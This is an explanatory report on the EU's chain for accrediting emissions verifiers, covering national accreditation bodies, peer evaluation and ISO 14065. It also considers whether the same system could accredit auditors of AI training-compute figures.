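# How the EU accredits emissions verifiers, and whether the same system could serve AI compute auditors

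## Emissions reports, verifiers and the bodies that check them

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is a market in permits, called allowances, to emit greenhouse gases. The EU caps the total that power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies may emit, and issues allowances up to that cap. Each allowance covers one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas. Once a year, each company gives up one allowance for every tonne it emitted. The company calculates its own emissions, and a private firm, the verifier, has to check the figure. A national accreditation body checks the verifier, and accreditation bodies from other countries check the national body.

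This chain is also relevant to AI regulation, because some laws now impose duties based on how much computing power was used to train a model. As with emissions, the authorities rely largely on the company's own count.

### A cement plant's report

An imaginary cement plant in Ireland emitted 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Some of the gas came from burning fuel and some from limestone, which releases carbon dioxide when heated, so the final figure depends on many scales, meters and laboratory results. The operator (the company that runs the plant) cannot choose its measuring method freely. It needs a monitoring plan that the competent authority has approved (European Commission, 2022). The competent authority is the public body that runs emissions trading in the country, which in Ireland is the Environmental Protection Agency.

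The plant measures its emissions from January to December under that plan and writes them up in an annual report. It must have the report verified and submitted by 31 March of the following year, here 2026, according to the calendar in the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*.

Verifiers work under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), usually known as the Accreditation and Verification Regulation. Before taking a job, a verifier must consider the risks, the hours needed, and whether it has the right people and accreditation. It then studies how data move through the plant, identifies where errors could occur, and plans how to test for them. During the checks, it traces figures back to their primary source, compares them with outside data and redoes calculations. At a cement plant, it might follow the figure for a month's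 coal from the supplier's invoice to the report. The operator must explain any number that looks odd and support the explanation with evidence. The verifier must also report any breach of the monitoring rules it finds, even if the breach is in a plan the competent authority approved.

At the end, the verifier gives an opinion on whether the report is free of material misstatement. A misstatement is an omission, misrepresentation or error in the reported data. It is material if, alone or together with others, it exceeds a set numerical threshold or could affect how the competent authority treats the report. A verified report can therefore contain small errors. The opinion carries "reasonable assurance", which the European Commission defines as "a high but not absolute level of assurance".

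The competent authority then accepts the report or sets the emissions figure itself, and it can also carry out spot checks and inspections. If misstatements, breaches of the plan or recommendations remain outstanding after verification, Ireland's EPA asks the operator for an improvement report by 30 June. Under the ETS Directive, the system's basic law, a plant without a satisfactory verification by 31 March cannot transfer any more allowances until a verifier is satisfied (European Union, 2024).

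By 30 September 2026 the plant must surrender allowances equal to its verified emissions for 2025, so a measurement error affects its costs. Suppose a badly calibrated scale takes 12,000 tonnes, or 2%, off the reported total. At the average auction price in 2023, which was €83.60 according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)538* (2024), the error would save the plant about €1 million. At the lowest price of early 2024, €49.50, it would save just under €600,000. *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026), from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, records a 29% fall in prices over three months in early 2026. Cement makers receive many of their allowances free, but this changes little, because a plant can sell any allowance it does not have to surrender. A scale that reads too high costs the plant money in the same way.

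A plant that surrenders too few allowances pays a penalty of €100 per missing tonne, which rises each year with inflation. For 12,000 tonnes the penalty would be at least €1.2 million. The plant still owes the missing allowances the following year, and the authorities publish its name. In the *Nordzucker* case of 2015, an operator had surrendered every allowance its verified report called for, but the authority later found that the report understated its emissions. The EU's Court of Justice held that the automatic penalty does not apply in that situation and left each Member State to set its own. An error that the verifier misses can therefore exempt the plant from the system's best-known penalty.

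Parts of this cycle may change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 17 July, would amend the ETS Directive, and the EU institutions aim to agree on the review in the first quarter of 2027.

### Who checks the verifier, and who pays

The operator chooses and pays the verifier, so a verifier that reports errors is criticising its own customer. To address this conflict of interest, the European Commission's rules give the verifier general duties to work in the public interest, maintain professional scepticism, and be independent of both the operator and the competent authority. A more practical rule requires the contract to let the verifier charge for extra time if the plant's data turn out to be more complicated than expected or if errors come to light. Under a fixed price, extra hours spent checking a suspicious number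 would reduce the verifier's profit. The rule removes that reason to stop checking, but the verifier still has an incentive to please the operator so that it is hired again next year.

The national accreditation body checks the verifier. *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), the general EU law on accreditation, defines it as the only body in a Member State that accredits with authority derived from the state. The body assesses whether the verifier is competent, issues a certificate if so, and keeps the firm under review afterwards. It can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. The verifier pays fees for this, so here too the party being checked pays the checker, although the accreditation body is not allowed to make a profit. The Member State must ensure that the body has enough money and staff, including for tasks that do not cover their own costs.

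An accreditation body could be lax, or weak in some technical field, so other countries' accreditation bodies assess it. European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of accreditation bodies that the EU recognises for this purpose, organises these assessments, which are called peer evaluations. EA's *Relations with European Commission* reports that 27 of its members have signed its mutual recognition agreement for greenhouse gas validation and verification, and that 248 accreditations in that field were valid at the end of 2025. The field may be wider than the EU ETS, so 248 is best read as an upper bound on the number of accredited ETS verifiers. The EU and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) fund this level more directly, through grants for EA's yearly work programme. EU funds may also pay for EA's secretariat, including technical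 work on peer evaluation.

Only governments and the Commission, which are publicly funded, sit above EA. Each Member State must regularly monitor its own accreditation body, paying close attention to the peer evaluators' findings, and make sure any failings are corrected. The Commission, together with the Member States, oversees the rules of peer evaluation and checks that the system works properly. It also has an agreement with EA that sets out EA's tasks and supervision. Either side may end the agreement after giving notice.

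The verifier examines the cement plant's coal invoices, the accreditation body examines how the verifier works, and peer evaluators examine how the accreditation body works. The Commission oversees the peer evaluation system as a whole. None of the levels above the verifier is responsible for recalculating the plant's 600,000 tonnes. If anyone does so after the verifier has finished, it will be the competent authority, which is outside this hierarchy and has its own powers to inspect.

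### Verification, certification, accreditation and designation

Four terms recur in this field, and people often use them loosely.

Verification is a check on a particular claim, usually about something that has already happened. For example, the opinion on the cement plant's report for 2025 covers that plant and that year.

Certification is a statement that a product, process or producer meets a set of requirements. For example, European co-operation for Accreditation describes how private control bodies inspect farms and other producers and certify them under the EU's organic rules. The certificate covers how the farmer produces food, and shoppers rely on it without seeing any figures.

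Accreditation applies to the firm that does the checking. EU law calls firms that test, inspect, certify or verify "conformity assessment bodies", a term that covers both the organic inspector and the emissions verifier. It defines accreditation as an attestation by a national accreditation body that such a firm meets the requirements for a specific activity. Those requirements come from harmonised standards, which are European standards made at the Commission's request, and sometimes from further rules for the sector. Because accreditation is limited to specific activities, a verifier accredited for the group that includes cement and glass may verify the Irish plant, but not an oil refinery unless its accreditation also covers refineries.

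Designation is a decision by a public authority to give a firm an official role. For instance, a "notified body" has to assess certain kinds of lift before a manufacturer can sell them in the EU. A firm becomes a notified body only when a national authority puts it forward to the Commission. Accreditation is the preferred way for the firm to prove its competence, but the authority still has to decide whether to put it forward.

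The difference between accreditation and verification matters most for what follows. Accreditation attests that a firm is competent to do a kind of work, but does not confirm any report on which the firm has given an opinion. If the cement plant's reported emissions prove to be 12,000 tonnes too low, the verifier's accreditation certificate is still true, though the accreditation body may well want to know how the firm missed the error. The phrase "accredited emissions data" blurs this difference. Only the verifier checks the data directly, and the layers of oversight above it make it more likely that the verifier is competent.

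### Training compute and the question of reuse

The EU does not require an independent verifier for every emissions report. Airlines now have to report the warming effects of their flights from sources other than carbon dioxide. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025) treats such a report as verified if an approved IT system fills it in automatically and the airline neither supplies nor alters the data. An airline that supplies its own data or uses its own calculation methods needs an independent verifier. So the case for a verifier is strongest where a company produces the number that its own obligations depend on.

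AI developers are in that position with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually given in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Lawmakers use it as a threshold because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and extra duties follow. Compute is a rough proxy for capability, since models trained with the same amount can differ a good deal. The reported figures come mostly from the developer, which runs or rents the chips and keeps the records of their use. Outsiders can estimate compute from what the developer publishes, but they rarely see the records.

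A firm that checked such a figure would be a compute auditor. There may be no accredited profession of this kind, but European co-operation for Accreditation lists the AI Act among the laws that rely on accreditation, in this case for the notified bodies that assess some high-risk AI systems. Those bodies judge whether a system meets the Act's requirements, which is a different task from counting the operations in a training run.

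The system for accrediting emissions verifiers might also work for compute auditors. A developer would pay an auditor to check its compute figure. A national accreditation body would vouch for the auditor's competence, and accreditation bodies from other countries would vouch for that body. A government could then rely on an opinion from an auditor it had never examined.

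## One national accreditation body per country

If a government relies on a verifier it has not examined itself, it needs someone else to have examined that verifier properly. When the EU ETS began in 2005, the EU had no common rules on who should examine verifiers.

### How the rules came about

An annex to the ETS Directive set out what verification should cover, but each Member State decided for itself which verifiers to accept. Some left the assessment to an accreditation body, while others had a ministry or an environment agency approve verifiers directly. A firm working in several countries could need several approvals, and getting one did not guarantee getting the others. In 2005, European co-operation for Accreditation issued guidance on recognising verifiers, but governments did not have to follow it.

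Accreditation had the same problem in other fields. Every Member State practised it, but no EU law governed it. In the preamble to Regulation 765/2008, the European Union blamed this lack of common rules for differences in rigour between countries. The regulation has applied since January 2010 to accreditation of every kind, from toy-testing laboratories to organic inspectors, and contains nothing specific to emissions. For emissions from 2013 onwards, Regulation 600/2012 tied verifiers to the 2008 system and set common requirements for their competence. The Accreditation and Verification Regulation replaced Regulation 600/2012 in 2019.

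The EU ETS ran for eight years before its verifiers came under common accreditation rules. A verification scheme can evidently start without such rules if governments tolerate verifiers of uneven quality in the meantime.

### What the state and the body must do

The European Union's regulation requires each Member State to appoint a single national accreditation body, which can be part of the government or a separate organisation. If it is separate, the state must formally recognise it and entrust it with accreditation "as a public authority activity". A private accreditation body is therefore using state power when it withdraws a verifier's certificate. In Germany, for example, a firm that loses its accreditation can challenge the decision in the administrative courts.

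The ban on profit means the national accreditation body cannot aim to enrich its owners or members. It may still end the year with a surplus and put that money into developing its own work.

Stricter rules separate the national accreditation body from the firms it assesses. It may not offer any service that those firms offer, so the Irish body could not verify the cement plant's report itself. It also may not sell consultancy, because if it were paid to redesign a verifier's procedures, it would later have to judge its own advice. Finally, it may not own shares in a verifier or have any other financial or managerial interest in one.

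Within the accreditation body, the people who assess a verifier may not decide whether to accredit it. The assessor writes up the findings, and another competent person makes the decision. This protects against any favouritism or grudge the assessor may develop after several days with the verifier's staff. But the second person works mainly from the assessor's record, so a weakness that the assessor missed or chose to leave out will probably stay hidden.

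The regulation also requires the accreditation body to have enough competent staff, protect confidential information and publish audited annual accounts. The body must also check that the firms it accredits do not burden their customers unnecessarily, taking account of a customer's size and the complexity of its technology.

When a Member State corrects a failing in its national accreditation body, it must inform the Commission. Articles 4 to 9 give the Commission no power to dismiss or replace a national body. The Commission can take a Member State to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking EU law, but that process is slow and is aimed at the government rather than the accreditation body.

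### When a verifier may apply abroad

National accreditation bodies may not compete with the firms they assess, or with each other. A verifier must normally apply to the body in its home country, meaning the one where it is legally based. It may go to another country's body in only three situations:

- Its home country has no accreditation body and has not arranged to use another country's.
- The home body does not offer accreditation for the activity in question.
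- The home body has not passed peer evaluation for that activity.

High fees, long waits and strict assessors are not valid grounds for applying to another country's accreditation body. If a verifier applies abroad because its home body does not offer the accreditation it needs or has not passed peer evaluation, the foreign body must tell the home body, which may send an observer.

A Member State that cannot justify the expense of its own accreditation body, or of a particular accreditation service, should as far as possible use another country's. The preamble strongly encourages this. A national body can also handle an application itself and ask a foreign body to carry out part of the assessment. For example, if the Irish body received a single application from a verifier of aluminium smelters and had nobody who understood smelting, it could get that expertise from a larger country's body,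 but it would still issue the certificate and be responsible for it.

These arrangements would help a new profession such as compute auditing, because the first auditors could apply before all twenty-seven countries had found experts in AI hardware. If one national body learned to assess such auditors and passed peer evaluation for the activity, auditors from countries without the service could apply to that body.

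### Certifying individuals instead

The Accreditation and Verification Regulation allows one exception to accreditation by the national accreditation body. A Member State may let individuals, but not firms, work as verifiers if a different national authority certifies them. That authority must meet separate requirements.

The option reflects a wider compromise in the 2008 regulation, which makes accreditation the preferred method but recognises that some national authorities may be able to evaluate checkers themselves. A Member State that relies on such an authority must send the Commission and the other Member States documentary evidence of the checkers' competence. Certification may suit a lone specialist who verifies a few small plants better than a procedure written for firms. But the regulation provides peer evaluation only for national accreditation bodies, so other governments would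 have to judge a certifying authority largely from its paperwork.

### What if verifiers could choose?

Suppose the EU dropped the home-country rule and let verifiers apply to any accreditation body. Body A spends ten days a year on each verifier and watches it at work on a difficult site. Body B spends four days, mostly reading documents. Both charge €1,200 a day (an invented figure), so a verifier pays €12,000 a year to use A or €4,800 to use B. Both certificates have the same legal value throughout the EU.

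A verifier that moves from A to B saves €7,200 and is less likely to have its mistakes found. Its customers have little reason to object. The cement plant needs an opinion that the competent authority will accept, and a verifier accredited by B can supply one. The plant might worry about errors that cost it money, but not about errors that save it money, such as a 2% understatement of its emissions, which was worth about €1 million at 2023 prices. The competent authority and the plant's honest competitors have the most to lose from a lenient accreditor, but neither chooses the accreditor.

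If A starts with 20 verifiers and half of them leave, its income from this work drops from €240,000 to €120,000. It still needs people who understand cement kilns and refineries, so even if nobody is corrupt, it has to either charge more per day, which drives away more verifiers, or spend fewer days on each, which makes it more like B.

The EU's lawmakers had a similar fear. They warned in the preamble that competition could commercialise accreditation, which would not suit bodies that are "the last level of control in the conformity assessment chain". They also wanted to save firms from collecting several accreditations for the same work, which they called "added cost without added value".

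The case for the ban depends on how much accreditors still differ in rigour after peer evaluation, which should force B to meet a minimum standard. If peer evaluation worked perfectly, A and B would differ only in efficiency, and letting verifiers choose would do no harm and might lower costs. With 27 countries and fields as specialised as refinery emissions, some difference in rigour surely remains, and a verifier looking for an easy assessment would have a strong incentive to find a more lenient accreditor. Competition can also reward strictness where customers care about reputation, and a verifier might pay extra for a demanding accreditor if investors read the verifier's opinions.

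The ban has two gaps. First, the home-country rule applies to each legally separate firm, so a large verification group with subsidiaries in several countries could seek accreditation for the one whose national body is most lenient, then send that subsidiary's staff to work elsewhere. This would be more expensive than simply applying abroad, because the subsidiary would need real competence and a real presence in its country, but it would be possible. Second, the lawmakers accepted that national bodies might compete for customers outside the EU, provided this did not affect their work or cooperation inside it. The second gap would matter for AI because many of the largest developers, and perhaps their auditors, are outside the EU.

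### The cost of a monopoly

A verifier that cannot apply elsewhere has to accept its home body's fees, delays and, up to a point, mistakes. Articles 4 to 9 set no ceiling on fees and no deadline for deciding an application. The ban on profit removes one motive for overcharging, but the body can still be slow or wasteful. A wrongful refusal is more serious. A firm may not try another body just because the first one turned it down, so it can be shut out of the whole EU market.

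Appeals are the main remedy. Every Member State must have a procedure for challenging accreditation decisions "or the absence thereof", so a verifier can also appeal when the body fails to decide. Where appropriate, the procedure must include access to the courts. Appeals work better against a clear refusal than against mediocre service. A firm that will need the same body's approval again in a few years may also be reluctant to sue it.

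Peer evaluators from other countries assess the body's general performance. They can find that it has too few experts or handles applications badly, but such a finding will rarely help a firm that needs a certificate before the next 31 March deadline. A government can also set the body's fees, as Germany does in a federal regulation.

Whether the monopoly is worth these drawbacks depends on whether unfair refusals are worse than undeserved certificates. A firm that is unfairly refused has every reason to complain, but the people harmed by an undeserved certificate may never find out about it. The EU designed the system mainly to prevent undeserved certificates, which seems right for emissions data, because a verifier and its customer can both gain from a lenient check.

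### Germany, France and Ireland

The regulation prescribes what a national body must do but leaves its legal form open, and countries have used that freedom.

Germany's Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle (DAkkS) is a limited company owned in equal thirds by the federal government, a group of the federal states, and industry, represented by the Federation of German Industries. Before DAkkS began work in 2010, Germany had many accreditors, each with its own sectors, so the single-body rule required the country to reorganise its accreditation system.

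The Comité français d'accréditation (COFRAC) is a non-profit association founded in 1994. The French government made it the sole national accreditation body by decree in 2008. Its members include accredited firms, their customers and public authorities.

In Ireland, a much smaller country, the Irish National Accreditation Board is part of the Health and Safety Authority, a state agency best known for enforcing safety at work.

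Each arrangement has a weak point. In Germany, industry owns part of the accreditation body, whose decisions affect firms that industry hires. In France, accredited firms belong to the association that accredits them. The regulation forbids neither. It bans the accreditation body from holding shares in the firms it assesses and requires it to be independent of them. It also requires a "balanced involvement of all interested parties", so that firms, customers and authorities all have some influence and none dominates. Ireland's accreditor has no private owners, but it is part of the same organisation as a regulator, and the regulation requires the tasks of the two to be clearly separated.

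State control could expose a national accreditation body to government pressure, a risk the regulation treats only briefly. The body must be independent of the firms it assesses and of "commercial pressures", but the same clause does not mention pressure from the government. The general duties of objectivity and impartiality ought to cover it. However, a government that owns a large power company, or wants to protect one, also appoints, funds and monitors the body that accredits the company's verifier.

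### Do fees weaken independence?

The preamble states that accreditation should in principle pay for itself, so the firms being assessed provide much of the money. This raises the same worry as with verifiers, because a body that suspends a customer may lose that customer's fees. Large testing and certification groups hold accreditations in many fields, so a body might hesitate to upset one.

Unlike the cement plant, which can replace a verifier it finds too strict, the verifier cannot replace its accreditation body. It can threaten to stop verifying emissions, but that would hurt the verifier more than the body. Nobody at the accreditation body may personally profit from keeping a customer, and the state must cover any shortage of funds for the body's special tasks. The home-country rule therefore also makes fee income much less dangerous than it would be in an open market.

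The reply is weaker where a body has few customers in a field. If three verifiers share the cost of its emissions experts and one loses its accreditation, the other two must pay more or the state must cover the shortfall. The duty to provide "appropriate" resources formally covers this, but a finance ministry and an accreditation body may disagree about what is appropriate.

### Would the EU's new product rules change this?

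In 2019 a new regulation made a large revision to the 2008 regulation, replacing its chapter on border controls and market surveillance (the policing of products already on sale), but left Articles 4 to 9 unchanged. A narrower 2025 proposal to amend the 2008 regulation concerns digitalisation and "common specifications", which are technical requirements that the Commission can set itself, for example where no suitable harmonised standard exists (Council of the EU, 2025). Neither subject has much to do with who may accredit.

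A planned European Product Act could replace the 2008 regulation entirely. The regulation belongs to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general rules for products, which EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, describes as a package of two laws adopted on the same day. Under the plan set out by the Council of the EU (2026), the act would combine a revised framework with the market surveillance rules, and a new Standardisation Regulation would accompany it. If the act replaced the 2008 regulation, lawmakers would have to copy, rewrite or drop each of the existing accreditation rules.

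In March the European Commission (2026) told Parliament that it expected to adopt the proposal in the third quarter. By September the date had slipped slightly, and Kroet (2026), in *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels*, reported that a draft was due for release on 6 October. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) also highlighted liability for online marketplaces and more centralised enforcement. Press coverage of cheap imports is a poor guide to how the draft would affect accreditation. The standardisation part had been released by 8 October, when EUbusiness published a response to it from three small-business organisations in *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

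European co-operation for Accreditation's *EA position on the revision of Regulation 765* (2025) praises the present system as consistent and reliable, and stresses that accreditation is a public task, separate from the commercial work of the firms under assessment. Its members are the national monopolies, so this support is to be expected. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV testing companies, argues that countries still apply and enforce common product rules very differently, and wants an EU Product Compliance Agency. Retail-News' *TÜV fordert EU-Agentur für Produktsicherheit und Compliance* (2026) lists accreditation among the tasks that the agency would bring together. The TÜV companies are customers of the accreditation system and also have an interest in dealing with fewer authorities.

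An EU agency that accredited firms itself would remove the differences between national bodies, so firms would have no reason to shop around. It could also afford specialists that a small country cannot. But the EU would have no peer bodies to evaluate the agency, so it would need another way to check the agency's work. The 2008 regulation and its national monopolies remain in force until Parliament and the Council adopt a proposal to change them.

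## ISO 14065 and the rules that apply at each level

The 2008 regulation determines who may accredit verifiers, but most of the criteria for judging a verifier come from international standards. Expert committees write these standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. For the EU ETS, the Accreditation and Verification Regulation makes them compulsory, in Annex II for verifiers and Annex III for accreditation bodies.

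The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the standards, some of them jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). "EN" before a number means that Europe has adopted the standard as its own. Two associations of accreditation bodies tell assessors how to apply the standards. EA does so in its document EA-6/03, and the worldwide International Accreditation Forum (IAF) does so in IAF MD 6.

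| Text | Who has to follow it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | How to run an accreditation body and assess applicants |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Verifiers of any kind of claim | Impartiality, competence and the basic steps of verification |
| ISO 14065 | Verifiers of environmental claims, including emissions | Additions to ISO/IEC 17029 for this field |
| Accreditation and Verification Regulation | Verifiers and accreditation bodies | The detailed law for the EU ETS |
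| EA-6/03 | EA's members and, through them, verifiers | How to assess EU ETS verifiers |
| IAF MD 6 | Accreditation bodies and, through them, verifiers | How to apply the 2020 edition of ISO 14065 |

EA-6/03 and IAF MD 6 are not law. EA (2025) requires its members to use its mandatory documents, but says these only ensure that everyone applies the standards consistently, without adding to or subtracting from them. The difference between applying a standard consistently and adding to it is small. For example, EA-6/03 (EA, 2022) requires verifiers to monitor the performance of everyone involved in verification every year, which a firm that had been doing so every second year would probably consider an addition. A verifier may depart from EA-6/03 if it can show that it meets the document in an equivalent way.

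ISO/IEC 17011 fills some gaps in the law on accreditation bodies. The 2008 regulation forbids them from selling consultancy, but a sister company with the same owner might still do so. According to a companion note from the European Commission (2012), the standard's 2004 edition allowed this only if the sister company had different top management, a clearly different name and no way to influence an assessment. The accreditation body also had to record which activities each of its assessors was competent to judge. The 2017 edition has replaced the 2004 text.

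### What ISO 14065 requires of a verifier

In *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2012), the European Commission explained ISO 14065 clause by clause to verifiers and accreditation bodies. It paraphrased the standard because ISO's copyright prevented it from reproducing the full text.

A verifier's managers must publicly commit to impartiality and document how they handle conflicts of interest. Someone must also oversee the firm's impartiality. Under EA-6/03, a committee is the usual way to do this, and a firm that chooses another way should justify it. If a verifier employs people known to have provided consultancy or technical help to a client, EA-6/03 classes this as a "high threat to impartiality".

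The firm also needs a process for setting competence criteria for each role, testing people against them and keeping the evidence. Under EA-6/03, a competent evaluator must watch new auditors at work on a site before the firm lets them act as auditors, whatever their experience and qualifications. A competent evaluator must watch them on site again at least every three years.

For the verification itself, the firm needs an enforceable contract with the operator, and a second person must review the work before the firm issues its opinion. The firm may outsource some tasks, but it must do this review and issue the report itself. EA-6/03 forbids sampling within a group of installations, so a verifier cannot check four of a company's ten cement plants and infer that the other six are in order. The firm must keep its records for at least ten years, even if it never works for the operator again.

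Verifiers must also have procedures for appeals and complaints, a management system to keep all these procedures working, and insurance or reserves in case a mistake harms a client. EA-6/03 leaves the amount of cover to each verifier.

These rules fit a company better than an individual. A verifier who works alone has to hire a second person for the independent review, and the Commission's guidance allows that reviewer to oversee the verifier's impartiality as well. This is a weak safeguard, since the verifier chooses and pays the reviewer.

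ISO 14065 is meant to work with any greenhouse gas scheme, so it leaves much to each scheme's own rules. The Commission's guidance compares the standard with the EU's 2012 rules and shows that the EU added a lot on impartiality, competence and the whole verification process, but nothing on legal status, liability, appeals, complaints or management systems. For example, the standard requires a team with the right expertise, while EU law requires separate accreditation for each activity group. The standard also requires the verifier to compare a report with agreed criteria. For the Irish cement plant, EU law supplies those criteria, including the approved monitoring plan and the numerical threshold for a material error.

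### How a standard becomes harmonised

A standard gains legal force in the EU in four steps. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/1835* (2020) records them for ISO/IEC 17029:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard. In this case it used a broad request from December 2007, known as M/417, to find the relevant international standards and adopt them as European ones.
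2. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrical counterpart adopt the text. ISO/IEC 17029:2019 became EN ISO/IEC 17029:2019.
3. The Commission and CEN assess whether the standard satisfies the request.
4. The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. It did so for this one on 4 December 2020.

From the date of citation, a firm that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. If the new text replaces an older one, the Commission can keep the old citation in force for a while to give firms time to adapt.

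A standard can wait years before the Commission cites it. CEN's 2020 standard for biobanks, which store biological samples, went uncited because it lacked an "Annex Z", the part that links a standard's clauses to the law, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/375* (2026). CEN added the annex in 2024, and the Commission cited the standard in February 2026.

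### Article 4 and its exceptions

For emissions verifiers, the presumption is in Article 4 of the Accreditation and Verification Regulation. It extends only "in so far as the applicable harmonised standards cover those requirements", and it excludes certain provisions altogether. The 2012 version had no such exclusions. The version in force since January 2025, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 4 Presumption of conformity*, excludes the following:

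- **Article 7(1) and (4):** the verifier's basic task, including checking that the report is complete and that the operator followed its approved monitoring plan.
- **Article 22:** what the verifier must do about errors and breaches it finds.
- **Articles 27(1) and 28:** the conclusions a verifier may reach, and when it may conclude that the scope of its work was too limited.
- **Articles 31 and 32:** when a verifier may skip a visit to an installation.
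- **Articles 43b(1) and (4), 43v and 43w:** corresponding rules for fuel suppliers, which now have to report emissions too.

If the cement plant's verifier has a conflict-of-interest procedure that meets the standard, the accreditation body must presume that the firm meets the regulation's requirements on the same points. Under the Commission's guidance, the burden of proving otherwise falls on that body. The regulation also names particular conflicts, such as verifying a plant's emissions after helping to maintain its monitoring system. The firm has to show separately that it avoids any of these conflicts that the standard does not cover. If the firm decides not to visit a plant, Articles 31 and 32 apply in full, however good the firm's procedures are.

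The presumption matters less here than in product law, where a manufacturer can usually prove that its product is safe without following a harmonised standard. Annex II makes the standard compulsory for emissions verifiers, so the accreditation body has to assess a verifier against both the standard and the regulation. The presumption mainly means that the body doesn't have to check the same thing twice.

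Other EU schemes have relied on the standards more heavily. Under Article 3 (*Presumption of conformity*) of the EU's 2016 rules for verifying shipping emissions, verifiers that met the standards were presumed to meet the rules' requirements, and the article excluded no requirements from that presumption.

### Which edition applies now?

ISO published the first edition of ISO 14065 in 2007. The European Commission's *Summary of references of harmonised standards published in the Official Journal* (2024) shows that a European version gained the presumption of conformity in May 2012 and lost it at the end of 2013, after the second edition had replaced the first.

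In the next revision, ISO moved the requirements common to all verifiers into ISO/IEC 17029, published in 2019, which applies to claims on any subject. The 2020 edition of ISO 14065 adds requirements specific to environmental information. Europe adopted it as EN ISO 14065:2021 and withdrew the 2013 edition, according to Genorma's *EN ISO 14065:2021* (2021). National versions can carry a later year. For example, a certificate from NAH (2025), Hungary's national accreditation body, cites "MSZ EN ISO 14065:2022".

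Accreditation bodies have moved to the new standards. Cofrac's *Accredited EU ETS verifiers according to Commission implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* lists French verifiers under ISO/IEC 17029:2019 and ISO 14065:2021. In Sweden, Swedac's *Scope of accreditation* (2025) for the research institute RISE corrects, after two years, a December 2022 decision that had left out the 2020 edition of ISO 14065.

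The reference to ISO 14065 in the Official Journal seems not to have changed. In February 2024 the Commission's summary still listed the 2013 edition as giving a presumption of conformity and did not include the 2021 edition. The European Commission's *The new legislative framework and the eco-management audit scheme* lists the later citing decisions, which concern medical laboratories and biobanks. The presumption therefore still appears to attach to the 2013 edition, which CEN has withdrawn, and not to the 2021 edition named on verifiers' certificates.

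EA's instructions, EA-6/03, are also out of date. EA wrote them for the 2013 edition of ISO 14065 and planned to update them in 2022. In October 2025, EA's list of publications still had the June 2022 version of EA-6/03 and the 2013 edition of ISO 14065, alongside a version of IAF MD 6 that already applied the 2020 edition. *Validation and Verification accreditation*, an undated list from the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, has the same mismatch. EA requires its committees to review their documents at least every five years, so EA-6/03 is due for review by mid-2027.

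This probably makes little difference to the quality of verification. ISO/IEC 17029 is cited, and the Commission's 2020 decision names emissions verifiers as one of its uses, so the presumption covers much of what the standards say about a firm's organisation. For the rest, the accreditation body can check the firm directly against the regulation. The mismatch could matter more if a firm appealed against a refusal and the two sides disagreed about which edition was binding. The regulation's wording could add to the dispute, because the 2012 version of Annex II identified the standard only by its title, which ISO changed in 2020. The UK's version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067, ANNEX II* (2018), avoided that ambiguity by naming EN ISO 14065:2013, which tied it to the old edition.

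### What could a general standard do without a measurement law?

ISO/IEC 17029 can apply to almost any claim, but a new field would also need its own detailed rules from the start. Cofrac accredits verifiers under the same two standards for FuelEU Maritime, the EU's law on ships' fuels, but it also applies a separate regulation written for that law. In a paper on the EU's scheme for imported goods, EA (2025) objected that a verifier accredited for emissions trading had not been assessed against the import scheme's additional requirements. If accreditation for one carbon scheme does not establish competence in a closely related one, accreditation to the general standard alone would be even weaker evidence of competence in a new field.

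Accreditation would still exclude careless firms and some dishonest ones. An accreditation body could check that an auditor has no stake in its client, tests its own staff, reviews its opinions before issuing them and keeps its evidence.

But the accreditation body could not tell whether the auditor had accepted the right number, because training compute has no equivalent of the EU's rules on measuring emissions. Without those rules, the cement plant could define its emissions as only those from burning fuel and report 240,000 tonnes, leaving out the 360,000 of its 600,000 tonnes that came from limestone. A competent and impartial verifier could confirm that figure, and another could confirm 600,000 tonnes for an identical plant that counted both sources. Both verifiers would have followed ISO/IEC 17029, provided each report stated its method.

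The missing rules could be set by a standard instead of by law. ISO 14064-1, for example, is a standard for calculating an organisation's greenhouse gas emissions, and an industry body could write a similar one for another field. EA has a procedure for evaluating such private schemes before its members accredit firms under them. A private scheme would at least make figures comparable among the companies that adopted it.

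The EU stated in the preamble to a 2008 decision on product law, which accompanied the accreditation regulation, that legal requirements should be precise enough for someone to assess conformity even where no harmonised standard exists. The EU ETS follows that approach and has its own regulation on monitoring. Without such rules, a company could choose the method that gave it the lowest emissions figure, and the auditor could only confirm that the company had applied that method correctly.

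## How a verifier is accredited and kept under review

An accreditation body applies these laws and standards to a verifier over a cycle of at most five years. It assesses the verifier before accrediting it, checks on it every year, and reassesses it before the certificate expires. Articles 44 to 53 of the European Commission's Accreditation and Verification Regulation set out the steps, and Articles 58 to 60 cover the people who carry them out. The assessors see only a few of the firm's verifications, but governments rely on the others too.

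### Activity groups

A firm applies for accreditation in particular activity groups, the numbered classes of emitting activity in Annex I of the regulation. Some groups cover one industry, such as oil refining (group 2), but group 6 covers cement, lime, glass, ceramics, mineral wool and gypsum. Plants that simply burn fuel fall into two groups. Group 1a covers plants that use only standard commercial fuels, and small or medium-sized plants that burn natural gas. Group 1b has no such limits, so a verifier needs accreditation in it to verify a coal-fired power station's emissions.

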